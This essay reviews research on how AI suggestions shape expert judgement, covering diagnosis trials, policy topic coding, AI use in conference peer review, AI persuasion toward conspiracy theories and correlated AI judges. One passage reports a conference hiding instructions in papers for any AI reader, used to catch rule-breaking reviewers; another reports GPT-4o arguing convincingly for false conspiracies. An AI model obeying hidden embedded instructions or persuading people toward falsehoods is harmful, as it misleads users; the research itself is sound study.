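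A larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, found that expertise gave more protection against wrong AI advice. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. For the public, these explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the research, said that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence.

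When the doctors saw the AI's answer before forming their own, they lost some of this protection and were more likely to defer to the AI, especially when its answer came with an explanation. This matters for drafts because experts usually see a draft before they have reached their own view. Chanda and colleagues' skin specialists had already committed to an answer when they saw CORA's, so more than the 35% who gave up a right answer might have missed the error in a finished draft.

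Specialist knowledge can reduce the AI's benefits as well as its harms. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases, but specialists did not improve, perhaps because the suggestions added nothing to what they already knew. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference between intermediate and senior doctors in how much AI helped them, but notes that its sample of 42 doctors may have been too small to detect one.

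Expertise therefore seems to help most when the expert has a definite answer and the AI contradicts it. It should help less when the AI leaves something out, because nothing in the AI's text contradicts what the expert knows. The diagnosis trials can't test this, since every case has an answer that the doctor must give. Testing it requires an open-ended task in which experts first decide what is worth including.

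### Four policy experts and a list of topics

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyse transcripts of interviews the researchers had held with prominent people about AI policy in India. The experts first drew up a list of topics with definitions, then labelled each paragraph of some further interviews with topics from the agreed list.

Drawing up the list of topics is partly like writing a rubric. In both cases an expert reads some examples, decides which distinctions matter and writes them down for others to apply. Nobody can label a paragraph "policing" if the list leaves that topic out, just as a grader can't penalise an answer for failing to mention an ambulance if the rubric has no such criterion. But a rubric also describes what a good answer should do, which a list of topics doesn't.

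Two of the experts worked from four transcripts without AI help. The other two had the same transcripts, plus a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and its labels for each paragraph. The unaided pair ended up with 27 topics and the aided pair with 12. The aided experts mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics instead of adding new ones. They questioned its broad labels at first but grew more comfortable with them as they went on.

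The contrast between 27 topics for the unaided experts and 12 for the aided ones exaggerates the effect. The unaided experts had individually found 14 and 21 topics, with 8 in common, and their joint list kept every one (14 + 21 − 8 = 27). The aided experts had found 14 and 12, with 6 in common, so they would have had 20 if they had kept everything too. They combined topics more strictly, perhaps because of the model's list or perhaps because they liked short lists. Before conferring, the unaided experts averaged 17.5 topics and the aided experts 13, and one expert in each pair had found 14.

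All four experts then discussed both lists and settled on 20 topics. The model's list covered 15 of these in some form but omitted civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as uncommon, although the experts' labels for civil society advocacy covered 16.4% of the first set of interviews. Policing and surveillance covered only 6%, but the experts insisted on keeping it. A rare topic can still be important to a policy analyst. Policing and surveillance made the final list because two of the experts had worked without the model.

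In the second stage, each expert labelled one new interview unaided and another with the model's labels already shown, which they were to check and correct. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 for the unaided labels and 0.72 for the aided ones. Average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute, an increase of 133.5%. The individual results vary a great deal:

| Expert | Kappa with the model, unaided | Kappa with the model, aided | Words per minute, unaided | Words per minute, aided |
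|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | not counted | not counted |

(Choi and colleagues left out the fourth expert's speed because of interruptions.)

They attribute the higher agreement to anchoring, and cite earlier research that found it in other professionals. Judges' sentences depended partly on the information they saw first, and law enforcement agents stuck to a mapping algorithm's first output even after researchers repeatedly suggested that they consider alternatives. But the labelling experiment doesn't show whether the cause was anchoring or automation bias. The third expert worked almost four times as fast with the model's labels, which might suggest careless checking, yet agreed with the model barely more than before. The first expert sped up only slightly but agreed with the model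 much more.

Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.00000000000001 for the difference in agreement. They calculated it from individual paragraphs, 176 in each condition, but paragraphs labelled by the same person are not independent, because someone who trusts the model in one paragraph will probably trust it in the next. The four experts' kappas rose by 0.19, 0.34, 0.03 and 0.55, and a paired test that counts each expert once gives a p-value of about 0.09. Each expert also labelled a different interview in each condition, so differences between the interviews may explain part of each increase. Agreement rose for all four experts, which is suggestive, but four increases this varied aren't enough to show how much it would rise for a typical expert.

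## Does AI assistance change the verdicts of peer reviewers?

Machine learning conferences produce tens of thousands of peer reviews a year, so they offer evidence on far more than four experts. Each reviewer describes a submitted paper's strengths and weaknesses, rates it on criteria such as soundness and presentation, and gives it an overall score. A more senior researcher, called an area chair, then weighs the reviews (usually three or four) and recommends whether to accept the paper.

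Peer review is close to what the cardiologist does when she comments on an AI system's answer and marks it pass or fail. Reviewers get their criteria from the conference, whereas she writes her own, but they still choose which strengths and weaknesses to mention. Several people also score the same paper, so researchers can compare reviewers who used AI with reviewers who didn't. But nobody knows the correct score, so a study can show that scores changed, but usually not whether they became less accurate.

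Most of the research uses reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Reviewers there began using AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at ICLR 2024 and three other conferences.

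### Two scores for the same paper

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, studied all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. They ran the reviews through GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, and counted a review as AI-assisted if its estimated probability of being human-written was below 50%. GPTZero also flagged about 1.7% of reviews from the years before ChatGPT, presumably by mistake. After subtracting that rate, the researchers estimated that 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. They call this a lower bound because they did not correct for AI text that GPTZero missed.

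They then compared scores for the same paper when it had received both kinds of review, which removes many other explanations, such as AI users happening to review better papers. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were on average 0.14 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). When an assisted and an unassisted reviewer gave different scores, the assisted reviewer's score was higher in an estimated 53.4% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap was widest for weak papers. When one human reviewer had given a paper the lowest possible score, scores in the assisted reviews were 0.45 points higher than those in the remaining human reviews.

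To see whether this affected acceptance, the researchers matched each paper that had exactly one assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an assisted score of 8 might be matched with one whose human scores were 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

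*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) provides a way to check whether a gap of 0.14 points in one review matters. In its analysis of ICLR 2024 and 2025, an extra point in a paper's average score multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 28. Papers had 3.8 reviews on average, so an extra 0.14 points in one review raises the average score by about 0.037 and the odds of acceptance by about 13%. This is close to the 13.8% that Russo Latona and colleagues found across all papers.

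The result for borderline papers is less certain. Their odds rose by 31%, which by the same calculation would require the assisted review to be about 0.3 points higher. The researchers also tested seven bands of scores, so a p-value of 0.024 in one of them is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. They had good reason to expect the largest effect near the threshold, but 4.9 points may be an overestimate.

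### Reviews written with AI and reviews written by AI

A reviewer may have written a flagged review and then asked AI to polish it, or AI may have written all of it. Russo Latona and colleagues couldn't distinguish these two very different kinds of influence.

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers on its own. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of how good human reviewers thought the paper was. For a sample of ICLR 2025 papers whose authors apparently hadn't used AI, its scores were 1.6 points higher than the human ones. The gap between AI-assisted and unassisted human reviewers of the same paper was much smaller, at 0.24 points (again for papers without detectable AI text). It was 0.4 to 0.5 points for papers that another human reviewer had scored at 3 or below, and disappeared for good papers.

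So most assisted reviewers were not simply submitting the AI's verdict. But some may have been, since the average gap would also be 0.24 points if 15% of them had copied a score as generous as GPT-4o's and the other 85% had been unaffected.

Better detectors would help, but they still mistake some AI-polished reviews for AI-generated ones. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026) took reviews from 2017 or earlier and asked AI models to improve only the grammar, flow and clarity. Pangram, another commercial detector, labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated, and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. Both detectors have a separate label for mixed text, which would have been correct.

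The best-known estimate of AI-generated reviews comes from Pangram, which sells the detector used and so benefits if the problem seems large. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reported that 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that over half of all reviews involved AI in some way. Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% probably includes reviews that were only partly AI-generated.

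AI polishing alone probably doesn't inflate the 21% figure much. Abdulhai and colleagues cite Emi's analysis, which found that AI did some of the editing or writing in a further 39% of reviews. Even if all of those were human reviews polished with AI, miscounting 3% of them would have added little more than one percentage point to the 21%.

A reviewer may jot down a few criticisms and have AI turn them into a full review. When Saha and colleagues simulated this, the models expanded the notes from an average of 163 words to 679. Most of the wording in such a review comes from the AI, but the verdict may be entirely the reviewer's. An AI-text detector examines the wording, so it can't establish who decided on the score.

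Saha and colleagues found that a model asked to polish a review may add new content if the reviewer uploads the paper or forgets to ask it to preserve the meaning. A reviewer could therefore follow a polishing-only rule in good faith and still submit a criticism that the model generated.

### What AI-generated reviews emphasise

Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers. Each paper had one review that Pangram classed as human and one it classed as AI-generated. They write in the abstract that the AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in their results are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3.

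GPT-4o then identified the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned. Human reviewers were 32% more likely than the AI-generated reviews to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticise its clarity, and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. The AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to mention scalability (whether a method would still work on larger problems).

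AI-generated reviews tend to be longer, which might explain why they mention some topics more often, but length can't explain why they mention clarity less. One possible reason is that human reviewers notice unclear writing because it slows them down, while a language model can easily produce a fluent summary of a badly written page.

These criteria are all legitimate, and a reviewer who forgets to ask about reproducibility might welcome the reminder. But as with the suggested topics in the social media posts, a change in emphasis can affect the outcome even when none of the comments is wrong.

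This comparison shows how reviews by AI differ from reviews by people. It is weaker evidence about experts who use AI for part of the work, because the sample did not include their reviews.

### Who chooses to use AI?

Emi argues that reviewers must be outsourcing their judgement, because scores rise with the amount of AI in a review. If reviewers were only using AI to express their own opinions, he would expect the average score to be the same at every level of AI use.

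Higher scores in AI-assisted reviews would show that AI makes reviewers more lenient only if the reviewers who used it were otherwise just like those who didn't. A reviewer with five papers to finish by midnight might give a weak paper a 5 instead of a 3, because a 3 would need a careful justification, and ask a chatbot to write up his notes. His review would be both lenient and AI-assisted, but the deadline would have caused the leniency. Comparing two reviews of the same paper doesn't solve this problem, since it controls for the paper but not the reviewer.

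Hurried reviewers seem more tempted to rely on AI. In the survey in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful AI use often blamed their workload. Some said they had relied on AI more than they intended because they felt overwhelmed.

Comparing AI-assisted and unassisted metareviews can be misleading. In a metareview, an area chair summarises a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. Sharma and colleagues found that papers with AI-assisted metareviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers with similar scores and unassisted metareviews. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide, it accepted only 44, while the area chairs had accepted 107. Chairs who followed advice like that would have become harsher, so the higher odds don't necessarily mean that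 AI makes chairs more lenient.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that chairs may use AI mainly to write up acceptances, which need less detailed criticism, or that lenient chairs may use it more. The same could be true of reviewers. But AI also gives higher scores than human reviewers do, so it is also plausible that reviewers copy its scores.

Detection errors add to the uncertainty. If GPTZero was wrong about 1.7% of the ICLR 2024 reviews, roughly one in ten of those it flagged had no AI involvement. Random errors would make the gap in scores look smaller than it is. But if GPTZero tends to mistake bland, courteous reviews for AI, and courteous reviewers also give higher scores, its errors would make the gap look larger.

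### An AI that comments on finished reviews

Random assignment avoids the bias that can arise when reviewers choose whether to use AI. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a randomized trial at ICLR 2025. They randomly selected 22,467 reviews to receive AI feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted private comments on it. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

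The system checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewers' scores, and the researchers designed it to improve existing points without suggesting new ones. Only 18,946 reviews received comments, because some needed no feedback and some of the feedback failed automatic quality checks.

Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviews in the group selected for feedback grew by 14 words more than those in the control group. That average includes reviewers who ignored the comments, while reviews revised after feedback grew by about 80 words. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised version in 89% of 100 cases. These cases all came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions,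 so they don't represent all the reviews that received feedback.

In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. This is a good use of AI feedback because it saved the authors from repeating an answer already in the paper.

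Another reviewer had complained that a paper on image classification didn't cover other visual tasks. The AI suggested asking how the method might be adapted to object detection and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer pasted in both questions word for word. The criticism was the reviewer's own, but the AI wrote the questions, so a system that isn't supposed to contribute ideas can still determine what the authors have to answer.

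The AI feedback hardly affected reviewers' scores. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group edited at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the average change in scores. After the authors had replied, 31.7% of reviewers who had received feedback edited a score, compared with 30.6% of those who had not.

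The effect on acceptance is less certain. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers for which at least one review had been selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers for which none had. This difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval, estimated from the group sizes, runs from about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The trial therefore can't rule out an effect as large as the 3.1 points that Russo Latona and colleagues found.

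Three features of the trial could explain why the scores didn't noticeably change: the reviewers had already settled on a score, the AI never suggested another one, and most of its comments asked for more detail without disputing the criticism. The trial doesn't show which of these mattered most, but it does show that AI can change the text of an expert evaluation without noticeably changing the average verdict.

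### Reviewers under different rules

Conferences have different rules about how reviewers may use AI. Kim and colleagues group the rules for 2025 and 2026 into four types. Some conferences, such as the computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV, ban AI completely. Others allow it only for help with language. A third group, which includes the machine learning conference NeurIPS under its 2025 rules, also lets reviewers use AI to understand background concepts. A few mainly require reviewers to disclose their use of AI. Abdulhai and colleagues say that ICLR 2026 forbade AI in reviews, but according to ICLR's own statement, reviewers who use it must disclose this and are responsible for what it produces.

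In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried two rules at once for reviewers' use of AI. Its organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explained in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025) that some researchers saw AI as an opportunity to improve peer review and others as a grave danger. The conservative rule banned AI, while the permissive rule let reviewers use it to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses or write the review.

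Half of the reviewers asked for their preference were happy with either rule. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,920 of these reviewers to one rule or the other and compared their scores on 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups. Scores under the permissive rule were 0.002 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6 (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071), which is practically no difference. Reviewers were equally confident under both rules, and reviews under the permissive rule were about 5.5% longer.

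The researchers also randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive rule to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the 15,191 that stayed under the permissive rule. Area chairs rated the reviews slightly higher under the permissive rule, but about half of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for review length.

The trial compared rules on AI use, and many reviewers broke them, so it doesn't rule out an effect of AI on scores. In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI. Under the permissive rule, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it prohibited. ICML also hid instructions in the papers reviewed under the ban, telling any AI that read them to include two phrases in its output. This caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own, and the conference rejected 497 of their submissions.

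Kim and colleagues ran a sample of the reviews of the 940 papers through Pangram, which classed 48% of those under the ban as human-written and 35% of those under the permissive rule. If those figures are roughly right, the choice of rule changed whether AI was involved for only about one review in eight. Even if AI had raised the score in each of those reviews by half a point, the average score would have risen by only about 0.06 points, too little for the trial to detect.

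The comparison between papers is more sensitive because it covers far more papers and the difference in AI use was larger (59% human-written under the ban, 37% under the permissive rule). By the same reasoning, it could still have missed an effect of about 0.2 points. It also mixes the effect of the rule with differences between reviewers, since papers under the permissive rule could go to reviewers who had specifically asked to use AI. The trial is therefore compatible with the small gaps at ICLR, but not with reviewers adopting the AI's scores on a large scale because a rule allowed them some help.

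The trial also mainly measures the effect on reviewers who follow rules, since a rule can change their behaviour. Under the permissive rule, they would mostly have used AI for reading and polishing. Reviewers who have AI write the whole review may do so under either rule, in which case their scores would cancel out in the comparison. At least one survey respondent thought AI might sometimes have led them to change their final judgement.

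NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to measure use more directly, but doesn't appear to have published results yet. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a consenting reviewer to work without AI, with an AI they can use freely, or with an AI and structured guidance. The same person can therefore review one paper with AI and another without it, which would separate the AI's effect on leniency from the reviewer's own tendency to be lenient. The conference also logs everything reviewers type into its tool and the AI's replies. Those logs could show whether the reviewer or the AI raised a criticism first, unless the reviewer also used another chatbot.

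## When is it a mistake to move toward the AI's suggestion?

If a peer reviewer raises a score after reading an AI's comments, the new score may be fairer. Experts also learn from colleagues and textbooks. If a cardiologist is reminded that some heart attacks cause nausea and hardly any pain, she can improve a grading criterion just as much whether the reminder came from a colleague or a writing assistant. An expert who never changed anything in response to a suggestion would be a worse expert, because what she writes unaided can be wrong.

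A shift toward the AI's suggestion isn't necessarily a loss. Suppose a cardiologist has written that a good answer must ask about chest pain, and the assistant suggests adding "nausea or breathlessness". If she accepts the suggestion, whether she has learned something depends on why she accepted it.

She may accept the suggestion because it reminds her of patients who had heart attacks without much pain. The suggestion has then given her a good reason, one she could explain to a colleague and that would be just as good if she had found it in a textbook. Or she may accept it because she is tired and the phrase is ready to use, so it mainly saves her effort. In that case the criterion may still be fine, but only because the model happened to be right.

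Sometimes a suggestion changes only which considerations come to mind. After reading about nausea, the cardiologist might write four criteria about symptoms and never get to the patient's medicines, which she would otherwise have covered. She could give a good reason for each criterion, but not for leaving out the medicines. This is the risk in what Bhat and colleagues call reactive writing.

Some of AI's influence comes from giving people good reasons. ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, cites research on chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories. The facts in the chatbot's replies were mainly what changed people's minds, and the replies also worked when people believed they were talking to a human expert.

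### If the assistant had argued the other side

Philosophers have a similar puzzle about beliefs in general. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, largely because Europe sounded more exciting. He later realised that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a certain philosophical distinction and Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and he was disturbed that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

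The same thought gives a test for writing assistants, which can be called the reversal test. If the same author, answering the same question, would have moved the other way with an assistant slanted the other way, her shift doesn't track the truth, because the truth doesn't depend on which assistant she uses. The cardiologist's addition of nausea probably passes, because she knows nausea matters and an assistant that told her to ignore it would not have persuaded her.

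The test seems too broad, because it isn't a mistake to learn from a good textbook, even for a student who would also have learned falsehoods from a bad one. But such a student isn't telling good books from bad, so any accuracy has to come from the book. We have reason to expect accuracy from a textbook because its writers and reviewers were trying to get things right. We have no such reason in an experiment where a random draw decides which side the assistant takes. A commercial assistant is probably somewhere in between, because its developer has good reason to get checkable facts right but less reason to worry about which of several true points it suggests first.

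An author can also pass the test without learning anything. If she rejects every argument against her existing view, she will move in only one direction, whether or not that view is correct.

In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the two assistants moved opinions about social media in opposite directions by similar amounts, so the two groups can't both have moved closer to the right answer. But these are group averages, and nobody wrote the post with both assistants. Some people may respond only to favourable arguments and others only to critical ones. The groups would then fail the reversal test even if no individual did.

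Each assistant may also have offered real arguments. Someone who reads that social media helps migrants keep in touch with their families, or that it keeps teenagers awake, has learned something. Participants may therefore have revised their opinions sensibly, given what they saw. If they made a mistake, it was treating one side's arguments as a fair sample. If an assistant will support social media whatever the facts are, its support is not evidence, and only the content of its arguments should count. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, so they had no reason to correct for the assistant's bias.

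Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole shift. They would expect people persuaded by arguments to change their opinions gradually as they wrote, but the posts were slanted from the first sentence. This evidence is fairly weak because it concerns the posts rather than the writers' attitudes, and because one good argument can persuade someone immediately.

Conspiracy theories make a better test because most of them are false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

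| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

The first two versions moved people about as far toward a conspiracy theory as away from one, so how far people moved was a poor guide to what was true. Instructing the assistant to be accurate gave the truth an advantage. In about 15% of the conversations where this version was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than before. How well people's opinions track the truth therefore depends partly on the assistant.

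Accuracy didn't completely remove the influence, though. Costello and colleagues think the model misled people with true statements by picking out suspicious facts and omitting their context. An assistant that suggests only symptoms to a cardiologist may mislead in the same way, but by accident.

People's sense of having learned something was unreliable. With the safeguards removed, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 vs. 3.84 out of 5) and said they had heard more new information (6.15 vs. 5.14 out of 10). These were conversations rather than writing suggestions, but an author who feels she has learned something from an assistant may be wrong in the same way.

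Rereading the text isn't a good check either. Vavova imagines an experiment in which you read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and find the data convincing. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden cues to make half of the participants misread the data, but they can't say whether you were one of them. Finding the data convincing doesn't show that you read them correctly, because the participants who misread them found them convincing too. Vavova argues that you should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think you are mistaken.

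The cardiologist's independent grounds could be a clinical guideline or notes she made before opening the software. Often she will only suspect that the assistant influenced her. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls situations like this "gray cases", in which learning about an influence gives someone a reason to investigate further but not to abandon the belief.

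### Why agreement isn't accuracy

If several experts reach the same conclusion separately, that is good evidence for it, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by coincidence. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they have all seen the same AI suggestion, because a wrong suggestion can lead them all to the same mistake. The oncologists who edited the same AI drafts agreed with each other much more than when they wrote alone, but they would have done so whether the drafts were right or wrong.

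Statisticians can calculate how much evidence is lost. Suppose n judges each estimate something, their errors have variance s² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average is

s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If the judges are independent, r is 0 and the variance is s²/n, so five judges reduce it to a fifth of s². If r is 1, the variance stays at s² and five judges are no better than one. With five judges and r = 0.5, the variance is s² × 3/5, or 0.6s². Since 1/0.6 is about 1.7, these five judges reduce the variance as much as about 1.7 independent judges would.

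Adding more judges soon helps very little. However many are averaged, the variance of their average can't fall below r × s², where r is the correlation between judges and s² is the variance of each one. Averaging any number of judges with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore never more accurate than averaging two independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for information sources in general.

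The formula describes only how much the average scatters and leaves out any error that all the judges share. If five graders see the same AI score and each therefore scores an essay one point too high, their average is one point too high. The average of five hundred such graders would have the same error, but it would look more trustworthy because so many people agreed.

When AI models act as judges, shared errors can make their agreement much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items,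 and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%.

By a rougher estimate, ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges on Kohli's tasks. People also share errors, but apparently fewer than the models do. Experts who all write with the same assistant could lose some of that advantage. How much they would lose depends on the correlation between their errors (r), which Kohli measured for models but not for people sharing an assistant.

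### What people picked up from a biased AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot studied AI influence on questions that have a right answer. In one task, people judged whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended the expressions in known proportions, so that half of the sets were more sad. A first group of 50 people, who saw each set for half a second, called 53% of them sad. The researchers then trained an AI on these answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. It exaggerated the small human bias because a model trained on inconsistent labels can gain accuracy by favouring the more common answer.

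New participants then did the task, first alone and then with this AI. Alone, they called 49.9% of the sets sad. With the AI, this rose from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same set, so they weren't copying it but had gradually adopted its bias.

Participants switched to another person's answer in only 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for the AI, and working with human answers didn't make them more biased. This was partly because the human answers were less biased than the AI's. To test the effect of the label separately, Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels. Participants changed their answer in 17% of disagreements when they believed the AI was a person, and in 32% when they believed other people's answers came from an AI. The label therefore mattered more than the answers themselves, although participants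 became more biased in both groups with swapped labels.

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They again answered before seeing an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always correct, and working with it reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Another overestimated by about 25 points on average, and working with it raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

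People seem to have learned from the good algorithm in much the same way as from the bad one. Glickman and Sharot point out that adopting an AI's bias can be rational for someone who believes the AI is better at the task. That belief may have been correct in the face task, where the AI was right about 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people whose answers had trained it. A participant who switched to the AI's answer may have been right slightly more often, while also helping to push the group's answers too far toward "sad".

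### When the model is more accurate than the expert

The best reason to accept a suggestion is that the model is right more often than the expert. Suppose that, on a set of yes-or-no questions, a model is right 90% of the time and an expert 75%. The 15-point difference comes entirely from the questions on which they disagree, so the model must be right on most of those. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 30% of the questions, and the model is right on three-quarters of those. Unless the expert can tell which disagreements she is right about, she will do best by always accepting the model's answer.

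She doesn't need to understand the model's reasons. If the truth had been different, a good model would usually have given a different answer, and she would have accepted that instead. A doctor relies on a laboratory report in the same way to make decisions based on a patient's blood chemistry. For example, AI helped the dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues in 2026 correct far more mistakes than it caused.

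Accuracy can matter more than independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models decide which of two answers was better. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were so highly correlated (0.56) that the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right on 93.3% of 400 pairs. A panel of 11, which added three Gemini models and five weaker open models, was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right on only 91.5%.

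That difference is only seven pairs, and it reversed on 300 pairs from a collection about safety. The three leading models averaged only 71% accuracy individually on those pairs, and the larger panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that accurate judges can make up for shared errors, but only on questions where they are much more accurate.

An expert who accepts a suggestion on these grounds therefore needs evidence that the model is accurate on her kind of question. A high average score may not reflect the model's accuracy on the unusual patients for whom a hospital needs a specialist. The argument also doesn't apply to anything the model leaves out.

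### Questions without an answer key

Two cardiologists might disagree about how heavily a rubric should penalise an answer that is medically correct but frightens the patient. Some of their disagreement may be about facts, such as whether frightened patients are quicker to call an ambulance, and a model may know the research better than either of them. But they could agree on all the facts and still give the fault different weights. Nobody can say that a model chooses the right weight 90% of the time, so the argument from accuracy doesn't apply to the weight.

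Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion. Vavova argues that people can still violate their own standards, so even if both weights are reasonable, it can matter which one the assistant suggests. If the cardiologist believes patients need the plain truth above all, but marks a frightening tone as critical only because the form suggested it, she has made a mistake by her own standards.

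Glickman and Sharot's last experiment shows how hard it is to call a shift a mistake when there is no agreed correct answer. Participants looked at photographs of six people and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. At first, they chose white men 32% of the time. The image generator Stable Diffusion showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers, and after seeing pictures from it, participants chose white men 38% of the time. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. The researchers acknowledge that the question has no definitive right answer, and they used population statistics to argue that the pictures had made people more biased.

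The reversal test works even for questions that statistics can't settle, such as how much a frightening tone should count. If the cardiologist would have chosen the opposite weight had the assistant suggested it, her rubric reflects the assistant's preference more than her own. That is a problem for a developer who consulted her to learn what cardiologists value, even if she is happy with the result.

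She might reply that her values have always come from teachers and colleagues, just as Cohen's belief came from Oxford. This is true, but other cardiologists had other teachers, so some of those influences cancel out when a developer averages many experts' weights. An assistant they all use can push every weight in the same direction. Averaging won't remove that push, which is a problem if the developer wants to know what these experts would have said without the assistant.

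Suggestions can still improve someone's values. The assistant might point out that a frightening answer could be especially harmful to a patient with panic attacks, and the cardiologist might decide that she had given tone too little weight. She can be more confident that she has learned something if she would still give tone more weight after reading the best argument against doing so.

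## Do suggested labels make an AI model look better than it is?

An AI model that influences everyone who uses it causes a further problem if their judgements are the gold labels used to test the same model. The model suggests labels, people review them, and the team grades the model by how well it matches the reviewed labels. The test is circular because every suggestion that a reviewer accepts without good reason counts as a correct answer by the model.

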